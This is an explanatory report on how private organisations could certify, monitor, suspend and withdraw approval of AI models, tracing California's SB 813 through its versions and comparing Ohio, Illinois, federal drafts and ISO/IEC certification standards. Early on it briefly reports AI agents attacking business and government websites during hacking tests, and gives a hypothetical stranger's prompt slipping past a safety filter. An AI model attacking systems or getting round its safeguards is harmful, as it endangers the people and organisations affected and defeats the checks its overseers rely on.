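# Withdrawing approval from AI models: how private certifiers could monitor, decertify and report to legislators

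## What a certifier approves, and why the approval needs upkeep

Certification of an AI model is a finding, by an organisation that did not build the model, that it meets a stated standard for stated uses and risks. Decertification is the withdrawal of that finding. The models are programs like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Several US bills of 2025 and 2026 would have private organisations certify them. A government would approve the organisations, which would assess models, monitor them afterwards and decertify any model that no longer meets the standard.

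Lawmakers' interest grew during 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) attacked business and government websites while testers were measuring their hacking ability, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Outside testing of AI is older than these bills and takes many forms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as the general term for outsiders assessing, evaluating, auditing or verifying AI models. Much of that work ends in a report, which describes the model at the time it was tested. A certificate stays in force after the testing, so the certifier has to keep it up to date as the model changes. If it is still valid in October, the certifier is vouching for the model in October, even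 if the tests were done in March.

### Two levels of approval

The arrangement has a precedent in electrical goods. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, recognises private laboratories rather than testing power tools or extension leads itself. The laboratories test and certify the products and authorise manufacturers to apply their marks. The agency wrote the rules in 1988 and recognised the first laboratory a year later, according to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Before recognising a laboratory, it evaluates the testing facilities and the laboratory's programmes for evaluating and controlling products, under the federal procedure that appears in J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to §1910.7* (2025).

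The product and the laboratory have separate approvals. A product can lose its mark while the laboratory stays in good standing, and a laboratory can lose its recognition. The trade publication ISHN reported that OSHA revoked the recognition of a laboratory called ARL after finding deficiencies in its testing and certification work. OSHA had given ARL the chance to correct them or ask for a hearing, but ARL did not ask for a hearing and OSHA judged its corrections inadequate. In that account, OSHA acted because it had lost confidence in the people doing the testing, and the decision did not depend on whether any particular product was dangerous.

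In AI, the certifier is usually called an "independent verification organization", or IVO. The government approves an IVO by granting a designation or licence, and ends that approval by revocation. The IVO approves a model by issuing a certificate (some bills call it a verification), and ends that approval by withdrawal. People can easily confuse the two and assume that the state has approved a model because it has designated the certifier. To prevent this confusion, California's SB 813, the September 2026 law that sets up designation there, requires a state agency to publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI model (GovBuddy, *SB 813*).

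### The life of a certificate

To get an office power strip certified, the manufacturer applies to a laboratory, sends samples and a list of parts, and names the safety standard it wants to meet. In the first assessment, the laboratory's engineers overload the strip, heat it and pull at the cord, then compare the results with the standard.

If the strip passes, the laboratory issues a certificate whose scope is limited to that model number, built from those parts, carrying up to 15 amps, indoors. The laboratory has made no finding outside those limits, so a fire in a wet garden would not mean the certificate was wrong. OSHA likewise recognises each laboratory only for a particular list of test standards.

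Surveillance means the checks a certifier makes between first approval and renewal. The laboratory tested a few samples and the factory has kept producing, so nobody at the laboratory has handled the strips now in the shops. OSHA therefore expects laboratories to conduct follow-up inspections at the factory, where the inspector mainly checks that the product is still the one the laboratory tested. Some events, called triggers, should bring the inspector back early, such as a report of a fire or a notice that the manufacturer has changed its wire supplier. A change large enough to call for a new assessment is a substantial modification. If the certificate has an end date, the manufacturer must also apply for renewal, and the laboratory repeats some or all of the first assessment against the standard in force at that time, which may have become stricter.

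Suppose the inspector finds thinner wire than the samples had. The laboratory can respond without ending the certificate. It can suspend the certificate, so that the manufacturer must stop applying the mark during an investigation. It can require a corrective action, such as a return to the old wire within 30 days. If the thin wire is safe at 10 amps but not at 15, it can reduce the scope and certify the strip for the lower load only. The laboratory withdraws the certificate if the manufacturer misses the deadline or the fault can't be repaired. Existing schemes differ on how long each step may last and when a certifier must take it.

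Withdrawing a power strip's certification works through other people, chiefly employers, who use laboratory-certified products to meet the OSHA standards that require testing and certification. Employers can't use a product without the mark for that purpose, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to keep the mark. Where no law or customer demands a certificate, withdrawing it may have little effect.

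### What the certificate covers when the product is an AI model

The power strip stays the same after someone buys it, but most people use an AI model over the internet, on the developer's computers, and the developer can change it for every customer overnight.

The central part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A version is one particular set of weights. Developers often replace the version behind a product without changing the product's name. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, by the developer or a customer. It produces new weights and sometimes quite different behaviour.

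What a user gets depends on more than the model's weights. A developer or a business customer writes standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Either may also connect the model to tools, such as a web browser, a company's email or a program that runs code. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests or answers, training that teaches the model to refuse, and staff who watch for suspicious accounts. Two businesses can run identical weights and have very different products, such as a chatbot that answers questions about train times and an agent with access to a payroll system.

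An evaluation is a set of tasks given to a model and a rule for scoring the results. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can find and exploit a software flaw. Others measure how well the safeguards hold when testers try to get round them. In both kinds, testers who get dangerous behaviour out of a model have shown that it is possible, but testers who fail have shown only that they could not do it with the time and tools they had. A more patient tester might succeed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's analysts add that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. Any danger the tests could not rule out is part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

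With these terms one can write out what a certificate for an AI model amounts to:

*Version V, running with instructions and tools C and safeguards S, poses no more than risk level R in uses U, according to tests T that ended on date D.*

Every letter in that sentence can change, most of them within a month. Suppose a certifier finishes testing an assistant for hacking risk on 1 March, when the assistant's only tool is web search. In mid-March the developer releases a new version under the same name because it is better at arithmetic. A week later the developer lets the assistant run code. Customers who do legitimate security work complain about a filter, so the developer loosens it. On 28 March a stranger posts a prompt that gets past what is left of the filter. By 1 April the assistant has the same name and certificate, but V, C and S have all changed.

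Each of the developer's changes in that story is reasonable, and none looks like cheating. The stranger's post would have undone the finding even if the developer had changed nothing, so a certifier who only compares versions would miss the problem.

In KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors*, Milad Pira, an assistant professor at California State University, Bakersfield, compared an AI audit to a medical checkup and suggested repeating it every six months to a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer changes something every two weeks and each change has a 2% chance of making the certifier's finding false. After six months and 13 changes, the chance that the finding has failed is 1 − 0.98^13, or about 23%. After a year it is 1 − 0.98^26, or about 41%. If the chance per change is 0.1% instead, the figure for a year falls below 3%. This calculation is crude because it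 treats the changes as independent and ignores the possibility that a later change repairs an earlier one. Still, a certifier can hardly choose a sensible surveillance interval without some estimate of the chance per change, and that estimate has to come from measurement.

No certificate will cover every risk. In guidelines for policymakers, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and colleagues warned that proper evaluation takes experts in fields ranging from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety, Jefferson Public Radio reported. A certifier that has skilled hackers but no clinicians can certify a model against hacking risk, but it should make no claims about how the model advises suicidal users.

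A certifier may approve the developer and not the model. SB 813 concerns audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a firm needs to comply with state law. A finding about a developer's procedures can remain valid when the developer releases a new version, provided staff still follow those procedures. But it tells buyers less about the version they are using than a finding about the model would.

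### Who relies on a certificate

The need for upkeep is clearest in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an auditor examined the model under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm's summary on Mondaq calls the phrase's exact meaning unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Suppose the audit is from March, the model then changes, and the harm happens in June. If the jury gives the audit full weight, it credits the developer with care over a version that the injured person never used. The jury may instead notice the gap and give the audit no weight, which leaves the developer with a much weaker defence than it thought it had paid for.

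Buyers have less time to check how old a certificate is. KERO described employers in Kern County, California, who use AI to screen job applicants and write interview questions. Pira advised them to test these systems themselves, even if the systems have been audited, because a tool built and tested on people from other places may not be accurate or fair in Kern County. That problem of scope exists even when a certificate is new. An old certificate adds another risk, because the buyer may skip the testing and rely on a finding about an earlier product.

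For insurers and investors, the loss is mostly financial. An insurer that bases liability premiums on an outdated certificate charges for a different level of risk than it carries. The same law-firm summary advises investors to ask whether a company has commissioned an audit, what the auditor found and how the company fixed it. An accurate answer from last year may describe a model that the company has since replaced.

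Legislators use certificates mainly to judge whether the system of private certifiers works or whether they must write stricter law. A list of models with valid certificates seems to show that the system works. If half the certificates on the list are out of date, legislators get no warning that they need to act. They are also the group least able to discover the problem on their own, since buyers at least use the product every day.

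### The position in December 2026

California has not yet designated any certifiers under SB 813. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office writes in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the law "takes effect Jan. 1" and that its framework is voluntary. The statute gave the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish its requirements for would-be IVOs, but the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), of September 18, moved the deadline up to May 1, 2027. The first designation will therefore probably come no earlier than spring 2027. An IVO's first annual report may not come until 12 months after its designation, so legislators should not expect one before 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, but registration is a lower tier than designation.

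No government appears to have designated an IVO yet. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 28 overview by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, names none. It reports that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license IVOs, with a bill possible in early 2027, and that Illinois has passed a law requiring annual independent audits for developers of the most advanced models. New York instead launched a public testing programme at Binghamton University in November, with more than 80 scientists who can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The programme has no certificates to give or withdraw.

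AI companies already hire evaluators under private contracts, but the state does not yet approve these evaluators. On November 18 the state published recommendations for mandatory, ongoing outside verification, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The expert panel also wants the state to license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and to revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of this is law. The legislature returns on December 7, and a law it passes in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028, as the podcast host Wiblin pointed out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

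There is no record of AI decertification to study, so the evidence has to come from legal texts, the rules of existing schemes, measurements of how models change, and theory and experiments on certifiers whose clients pay them. The history of private certifiers in other industries and evaluators' accounts of their own capacity are also relevant to what a legislator could expect from an annual report.

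## What statutes and bills say about withdrawing approval

There are no AI decertifications to study, so the wording of laws and bills is the closest thing to evidence of how withdrawal would work. California's SB 813 is the most useful text because its author added a duty to decertify in March 2025, made the duty more detailed the next winter, and removed it in June 2026.

When Sen. Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in February 2025, it would have required occupational therapists to keep client records for ten years instead of seven. On March 26 he replaced the whole text with a scheme for certifying AI, which appears in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025).

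### The duty to decertify

Under the March text, the Attorney General would designate private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) for three years at a time. Each applicant would have to submit a plan specifying the scope and duration of its certificates, including "technical thresholds for updates requiring renewed certification". The applicant would also have to explain how developers should report risks and incidents to it, and how it would respond to a developer that fell out of compliance. Once designated, the MRO would have to carry out its plan and decertify any model or application that did not meet the MRO's requirements.

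The MRO set those requirements itself. The Attorney General could reject a weak plan but not modify it, so nobody in government could tighten a threshold that looked too loose. For example, one applicant might propose to retest a model whenever the developer changes the weights, and another only when the model's score on a hacking test rises by ten points. An update that improved only the model's arithmetic would require a retest under the first plan but not the second. Both plans contain a technical threshold, as the bill required. The Attorney General had to consider how rigorous each applicant's methods were, but the bill set no minimum standard.

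The bill was also inconsistent, requiring the MRO to certify that *developers* exercised heightened care but to decertify *models and applications*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for an April 29 hearing, noted that it was unclear whether MROs were to certify developers, their products or both. If the certificate belongs to the developer, a bad update to one model might lead to the loss of approval for every product it sells, or might not affect approval at all. McNerney agreed to an amendment, added to the bill on May 1, under which MROs would certify specific models and applications.

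### Revoking the certifier's designation

The March text also let the Attorney General revoke an MRO's designation on any of five grounds:

- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- it systematically failed to follow the plan
- a material change compromised its independence from the AI industry
- technology had evolved so far that its methods no longer ensured acceptable levels of risk
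- a model or application it had certified caused a significant harm

The fourth ground is unusual because it can apply to a certifier that has done nothing wrong. The Attorney General could remove an MRO that followed its plan exactly if the newest models easily passed its tests. The fifth ground gives a certifier a reason to withdraw a certificate before harm happens, but it may also give the certifier a reason not to disclose a near miss.

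A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity thought the grounds for revoking a designation were too narrow. On its reading, an MRO would keep its designation if its plan misled the state but not "materially", if it broke its plan only now and then, or if its certified models caused repeated harm that fell short of "significant". The coalition also read the bill as requiring the Attorney General to designate at least one MRO, even if no applicant was good enough.

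Committee staff had a more practical worry about how the Attorney General would learn of grounds for revoking an MRO's designation. The bill's only sources of information were the MRO's audit of its own independence and its annual report. Staff also doubted that the office had the capacity to "continuously monitor the monitors". This looks like the stronger criticism, because widening those grounds does little if the only regular information comes from the organisation that stands to lose its designation.

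### What a certificate was worth in court

The main benefit of certification for developers was legal protection. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, defendants could raise an affirmative defence that an MRO had certified the model at the time of the injury, which would defeat the claim even if everything the plaintiff alleged was true. The March text made an exception only for intentional misconduct. Committee staff called this "near total immunity" and noted that it protected anyone sued, including a business that deployed the model. In their example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and a pedestrian dies. The family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

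In its objection, the coalition imagined an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. It wrote that the developer would keep its legal protection even if the Attorney General had taken steps to remove the MRO's designation and "even if the MRO had begun to decertify" the developer. The bill's text supports this reading. The defence depended on whether the model had a certificate on the day of the injury, and the bill had no intermediate state, such as suspension, in which a certificate would stop protecting the developer while the certifier investigated.

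In support of the shield, the bill's findings state that lower litigation risk encourages investment and promotes care. Because certification was voluntary, the shield also gave developers a reason to pay for it. Withdrawal had force because a developer that lost its certificate would have faced ordinary negligence suits from that day on. Without the shield, victims would keep their right to sue, but losing certification might have little effect on a developer.

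McNerney responded by weakening the shield. Under the amendments of May 1, 2025, certification created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, which a plaintiff could overcome with admissible evidence to the contrary. The presumption covered only developers, so the company in the self-driving example would have lost its protection. Protection still depended on whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened.

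A hypothetical case shows how much the successive versions differ. On June 3 a certifier finds that a certified assistant no longer meets its requirements, and it gives the developer 30 days to fix the problem. The assistant injures someone on June 20. The developer misses the deadline, and the certifier withdraws the certificate on July 5.

Under the March 2025 text, the claim fails if the developer shows that the certificate was in force on June 20. Under the May 2025 text, the certificate creates a presumption in the developer's favor, but the plaintiff can try to rebut it with the certifier's June 3 finding. The finding would be very strong evidence, so the presumption would probably fall if the plaintiff could obtain the finding. Under the text the Senate passed in January 2026, the certificate has no stated effect on the case.

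The signed law has no certificate, only a rule that an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An audit done in March still counts as evidence after the auditor has changed its mind, or even after the state has removed the auditor's designation, though the plaintiff can tell the jury about either event. The law therefore addresses the coalition's objection by making every audit weak evidence, but it doesn't end the legal benefit when the audit's finding stops being true.

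This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California asked for in 2025, when they argued that courts could already weigh a company's compliance with good standards. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, still objected in August 2026 that nobody had defined the "identified standards" that would carry weight in court, and that juries might come to expect a voluntary audit. Under the law, failure to comply with a standard can't by itself create liability, which answers part of that concern.

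### The version the Senate passed

The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025. When McNerney revived it on January 5, 2026, amendments replaced MROs with IVOs and gave the power to designate them to a new state commission instead of the Attorney General. The same amendments deleted the presumption of reasonable care, according to CalMatters' Digital Democracy record of the bill's versions.

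The January text had the most complete rules of any version of SB 813 for the period after certification. Before designating an IVO, the commission had to consider whether the IVO's procedures for supervising certified models were adequate. These included monitoring for risks that arise when someone fine-tunes or modifies a model, and checking that existing safeguards were still in use. If the safeguards failed, the IVO would prescribe corrective action and oversee it. The IVO also needed a procedure for revoking the certificate of a developer or deployer that did not take the required action "within a timely manner". Developers had to tell the IVO about material changes in a model's risks, including changes from fine-tuning.

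The text also required more precise standards. Each applicant had to define an acceptable level of risk, choose measurable indicators with target levels, and describe how it would check that certified models kept meeting those targets. This made the duty to decertify much easier to apply, because an IVO would find it hard to overlook a model that missed its published target. But the IVO still set the target, and the text left "timely" vague enough to mean a week or a year.

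However, the fifth ground for revoking an IVO's designation became narrower. It now applied only if a certified model caused a material harm of the type the IVO was designated to verify. That seems fair to a certifier that tests hacking ability and has no expertise in medical advice. But it also means that no IVO could lose its designation on this ground over a type of harm that none of them was designated to verify.

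The amendments left an outdated cross-reference in the bill. IVOs had to implement the plan submitted under section 8898.2, but plans had moved to section 8898.4, and section 8898.2 now listed the commission's own duties. The Senate's floor analysis of January 23 still included an estimate of what the presumption of reasonable care would cost the courts, although the presumption was no longer in the bill. In the same document, TechNet, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was reasonable, because a developer would have paid for certification, accepted continuous supervision and risked a public withdrawal, with no benefit beyond the certificate's value to customers.

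The Senate passed this version by 31 votes to 7 on January 27. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced the vote in *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, in which the expert panels' job was still to "certify and monitor".

### How the duty disappeared

On June 16, 2026, McNerney rewrote the bill in the Assembly. Under the new text, the commission would publish two tiers of voluntary standards, one for compliance with state law and one for models that went well beyond it. IVOs were auditors qualified to apply the higher tier, and they no longer had to certify, supervise or decertify models. When designating an IVO, the commission still had to consider whether the applicant could verify that a model "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk, and could decide whether the model needed continuing monitoring. An IVO therefore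 had to be able to keep its findings current, but had no duty to do so.

By August 24 the bill had also dropped those criteria, the commission and both tiers of standards, and had given the work to the Government Operations Agency. Until August 26, four days before the final votes, a covered audit assessed whether an AI system or model met the minimum requirements of state law for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the signed law it assesses internal controls instead. The August 26 amendments also removed a ban on any financial dependence on the party being assessed. The signed law lets an IVO accept payment from that party at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

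The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6, and the Senate agreed to the changes 37 to 0. Gov. Gavin Newsom signed it as Chapter 179 on September 9, the same day he signed AB 1405. AB 1405's register of auditors comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

Legislative staff did not explain in that summer's analyses why the duty to decertify had been removed. The closest thing to a stated reason is in a June announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, which says the two legislators were amending SB 813 and AB 1405 "to work in concert", with one bill producing voluntary standards and the other a registry of auditors. Neither bill needed a certificate under that arrangement.

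The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (July 1, 2026) lists earlier California bills with mandatory audits. SB 53 (the most advanced models), SB 243 (companion chatbots) and SB 503 (AI in health care) each contained an audit requirement in an earlier version and lost it. Committee staff quoted a letter in which business groups opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". Staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, by what standards, and how to hold auditors accountable. If that was right, it made sense to settle who could be a certifier before giving certifiers the power to withdraw approval.

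Cost probably contributed to the August changes. Assembly Appropriations staff had estimated that the commission and its standards would have unknown continuing costs, likely in the tens of millions of dollars, even though the standards would be voluntary. The state's Department of Technology had also warned that the commission's work would overlap with its own duties under SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every sector that uses AI. These objections don't prove why any particular clause was removed, but they do show that by August a commission, let alone a certificate, had few defenders among the people who would have to pay for it or work with it.

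Anthropic, which supported the signed version, distinguished the two kinds of assessor more sharply than the law does. It wrote that AI audits look at a company's internal controls, while IVOs have the expertise to assess the advanced models themselves. The law defines an IVO as an auditor with that expertise, but it does not require an IVO to assess any models, and no developer has to hire one.

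### What the signed law lets the state withdraw

What remains is the designation of the IVO itself. The Government Operations Agency must develop procedures for suspending or ending it, and GovBuddy reproduces the six matters that the procedures must take into account:

- failures to adhere to appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
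- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- failure to keep adequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls into question the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

This improves on the 2025 text in some ways. The state can suspend an IVO, so it can act on a suspicion without ending the IVO's business. The matters covered also go beyond the IVO's plan to include its honesty in individual audit reports and its handling of secrets. Under the 2025 text, an IVO whose copy of an advanced model's weights was stolen might have kept its designation, unless the theft fitted one of the five grounds.

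Two of the old grounds have no direct successor. Harm caused by a model that the IVO approved is not on the list, because IVOs no longer approve models. The ground for obsolete methods is also gone, which is a bigger loss, because an auditor's methods can go out of date whether or not it issues certificates. The agency might treat outdated tests as a question of competence, and it must regularly revise its own criteria to reflect technological developments. But the three-year limit on designations has also disappeared, so an IVO that met the criteria in 2027 does not automatically have to meet them again in 2030. Unless the agency puts an expiry date into its procedures, a designation will continue until the state finds a reason to end it.

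| Version of SB 813 | Duty to decertify models | Effect in court | Removing the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Yes | Affirmative defence for anyone sued | Attorney General may revoke on five grounds; designation lasts three years |
| May 1, 2025 | Yes | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Same |
| January 5, 2026 | Yes, with supervision and corrective action | None stated | Commission may revoke on five grounds, the one for harm narrower; three years |
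| June 16, 2026 | No | None at first; "relevant to, but not conclusive of" from July 2 | Commission to write procedures covering five matters; no stated term |
| September 9, 2026 (signed) | No | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" | Agency to write procedures covering six matters; no stated term |

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 moved the agency's deadline up to May 2027 and called for expert recommendations on outside verification by November 16, 2026. The state published them on November 18. An executive order can speed up an agency's work, but a duty to decertify models would need a new statute. The experts proposed revoking the licences of IVOs that lose their independence or expertise. These grounds resemble two of those from 2025, and the expertise ground might bring back something like the rule on obsolete methods.

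### Ohio, Illinois and other states

Ohio's HB 628 keeps the certificate that California dropped. It lists four grounds on which an IVO must revoke its verification of a model (SB 813's term was "decertify"). It also makes withdrawal of an IVO's own licence mandatory, whereas every version of SB 813 gave the state some discretion.

Mandatory grounds for revocation help a certifier with a difficult client, because it can reply that it has no choice. They may also make the certifier slower to establish those grounds. A certifier that could quietly suspend a certificate for two weeks might record a failed test at once, while one that must revoke might run the test again first. Similarly, a state that must end an IVO's licence on stated grounds may hesitate to establish them, especially if only one or two IVOs are operating. Whether this happens in practice depends on how people act under pressure,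 which can't be determined from Ohio's wording.

Illinois uses audits instead of certificates. Under SB 315, developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and carry the lead auditor's signature. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary. This avoids the awkwardness of decertification, but it also means there is no approval to withdraw when a developer stops complying. If the developer drops a safeguard in February, the January report becomes out of date, and a new one is due within the year.

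Laws elsewhere have not gone that far. Besides Virginia's study and New York's testing programme, there is a pilot programme in Connecticut. TechNet cited the Connecticut programme and Ohio's bill as evidence that developers would face conflicting rules in different states.

### The federal deadlines

The federal proposals pay more attention to monitoring over time. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and could suspend or revoke their licences. Each large developer would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year to verify its continued compliance with the act and assess how well it was managing risk. Developers would have to give the IVO timely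 access to unredacted documents, staff and records. California's signed law gives IVOs no such right of access, so an IVO there learns about a change to a model only if its contract with the developer provides for it or the change becomes public. The draft also treats a bad result differently, with the Center referring the matter to the Attorney General or another federal agency for possible enforcement.

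The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would set the tightest deadlines of the texts compared here. It would require assessments at least every six months and a supplemental report within seven days when an earlier finding no longer holds. If there is an imminent catastrophic risk, it would require a referral within 72 hours and allow the Secretary of Commerce to issue emergency orders.

To see what these rules would do, suppose an assessor finishes assessing a model on March 1, so the next assessment is due by September 1. On March 2 the developer changes the model and, without realising it, makes one of the findings false. Nothing happens until August 20, when the assessor repeats an old test while preparing the next assessment and the model fails it. Assume the deadlines run from that failure.

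If the failure suggests an imminent catastrophe, the referral is due by August 23. The Secretary can then act four days before the supplemental report is due, which is sensible because an emergency may not leave time for a written report. If the failure is serious but not catastrophic, the report is due on August 27 and no separate referral is required. By then the model has been running for 178 days under a false finding, and the seven-day deadline accounts for only the last week.

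If the developer instead notices the problem on March 9 and tells the assessor that day, the supplemental report is due on March 16, two weeks after the change. The difference between two weeks and nearly six months comes entirely from how soon somebody notices. Requiring developers to report changes promptly, or retesting more often, would shorten the delay far more than cutting the deadline from seven days to three. The January 2026 version of SB 813 required developers to disclose material changes but did not specify a number of days.

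An emergency order from the Secretary also binds the developer directly, whereas withdrawing a certificate works only through the people who rely on it. The order's direct force is an advantage when a model can help someone attack a power grid, since losing the certificate would not stop the attacker. An emergency order would be excessive for ordinary defects, such as an assistant that has begun to give poor legal advice, and the supplemental report would have to serve as the warning.

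### What the texts leave out

The versions of SB 813 that included decertification gave developers no way to contest it, such as a hearing or a second test, and no right to a written explanation. Those versions also gave certifiers no right to a hearing before losing their designation, whereas OSHA offered the laboratory ARL one. General administrative law might have given certifiers a hearing anyway, because the state would have made that decision. A private body would have decided whether to decertify a model, so the developer would have had to rely on whatever its contract provided.

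The lack of an appeal could easily leave the public less protected. If a mistaken withdrawal could ruin a client and there is no procedure for correcting it, a certifier has a reason to wait until it is certain. It may never be certain about an AI model, because the tests are so hard to interpret. A quick suspension followed by a quick review would let it act on weaker evidence.

There was also no duty to tell anyone when a model lost its certification. The January 2026 text required a public register of IVOs and their standards, but not of the models they had certified. An IVO had to cover certifications and remedial measures in its annual report to the legislature, so a hospital using a model decertified in February might not have learned of it from an official document until the following winter. No version dealt with customers who had already built a product on the model. They might have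 needed weeks to move to another one, but no clause provided for a notice period or required the developer to supply a safer version in the meantime.

Regulations or the certifier's own plan could have filled most of these gaps, and the January text gave the commission power to write regulations. A gap in a bill is therefore weaker evidence than a duty in one, because the scheme might still have provided what the legislature did not guarantee.

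Even without gaps, the bill would have left the hardest part of decertification to the certifier. In each of the three versions with a duty to decertify, the certifier would have had to write the requirement, test the model against it, decide whether the model had failed, and then act against a developer that was probably paying it. The bill's text shows whether decertification was mandatory and had a deadline, but not whether a certifier would have run the test that triggered the duty.

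## The written rules of existing certification schemes

A certifier could borrow most of the procedure for decertifying an AI model from existing schemes. Certifiers already suspend and withdraw approvals of factories, software firms and electrical equipment, mostly under standards that two international bodies, ISO and IEC, publish jointly. These standards cover who decides, what happens to the certificate during an investigation and who hears an appeal. They set few deadlines and leave others to specify the tests.

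### Approving an organisation

ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs certifiers of management systems, which are the policies, procedures and records an organisation uses to run part of its work, such as information security. India's accreditation board, NABCB, checks certifiers much as OSHA checks laboratories. It reprints the standard's clauses in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form that certifiers fill in when they apply.

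A certificate runs for three years. It starts with a two-stage audit, in which the first stage looks mainly at documents and the second at whether staff follow them. Surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, and a full recertification audit comes in the third, before the certificate expires. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. After that, the rule is at least one per calendar year, so audits can be more than a year apart. If a certifier approves a firm on 15 June 2027, it can do the first surveillance audit in January 2028 and the second in early June 2029, 17 months later.

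A surveillance audit must cover complaints, changes, the client's internal audits and the problems found last time, but it need not cover the whole system. Between visits, the certifier relies on a contract that requires the client to report without delay anything that may affect its ability to meet the standard. The certifier may also audit at short notice or unannounced to follow up a complaint or a change, if it has told clients in advance under what conditions it might do so.

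The standard gives three examples of cases in which a certifier must suspend:

- the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements
- the client does not allow audits at the required frequency
- the client asks for a suspension

A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid. The certifier sets a deadline for fixing the problem, and if the client misses it, the certifier must withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope. A suspension may last longer than six months. That figure is often quoted as the limit, but it comes from a note saying that most suspensions would not last longer, and notes in ISO standards are guidance.

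Certifiers turn these clauses into their own procedures. DNV's *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate* treats a serious accident as a possible sign that the management system does not work. DNV normally suspends a certificate before withdrawing it, but in a serious case it may withdraw the certificate immediately. BSI's *Understanding the status of your certification* lists failed product tests and refused visits among the grounds for withdrawal.

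Under 17021-1, a certifier needs less review to maintain a certificate than to suspend or withdraw it. After a surveillance audit, the certifier may maintain the certificate on the audit leader's positive conclusion alone. If the leader finds something that could lead to suspension or withdrawal, other qualified staff must review the case. This review reasonably protects clients from careless auditors, but it also means that an auditor who is unsure how serious a problem is can spare colleagues work by calling it minor.

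### Approving a product

ISO/IEC 17065 governs certifiers of products, processes and services, so it is the closer model for an AI certificate. IECEx, an international scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, uses the standard's wording in its *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014).

ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for product certifiers, lets each certification scheme decide how long certificates last and how often checks take place. If a client may keep putting a certification mark on its products, the certifier must carry out periodic surveillance. The client must also report changes, including modifications to the product itself.

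Another clause of ISO/IEC 17065 that would help with AI requires the certifier to consider any change that affects the certification. According to a note, such changes can include new information the certifier obtains after approving the product. The certifier would therefore have to respond to the stranger's prompt in the first section's example.

When the certifier confirms a fault, it can withdraw the certificate, suspend it, reduce its scope, or continue it with conditions such as extra surveillance. Someone who took no part in the testing makes the decision. After a suspension or withdrawal, the certifier has to correct its public information so that nothing suggests the product is still certified.

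The public may not hear that a certificate has been withdrawn, and a buyer who doesn't ask may go on trusting it. The certifier must confirm on request whether a certificate is valid, but each scheme decides how much of the product directory to publish. ISO/IEC 17021-1 has similar rules and also requires certifiers to keep most information about a client confidential unless the client agrees to its release or the law requires it.

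### What an AI management certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, requires an organisation to assess the risks of the AI it builds or uses and to choose controls for them. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for bodies that certify organisations against 42001. It adds requirements to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and keeps the same three-year certification cycle.

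Several additions concern competence. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year with AI systems. The team must be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. A certifier may not subcontract audits. It can hire an individual hacking expert but can't send that part of the work to an evaluation company.

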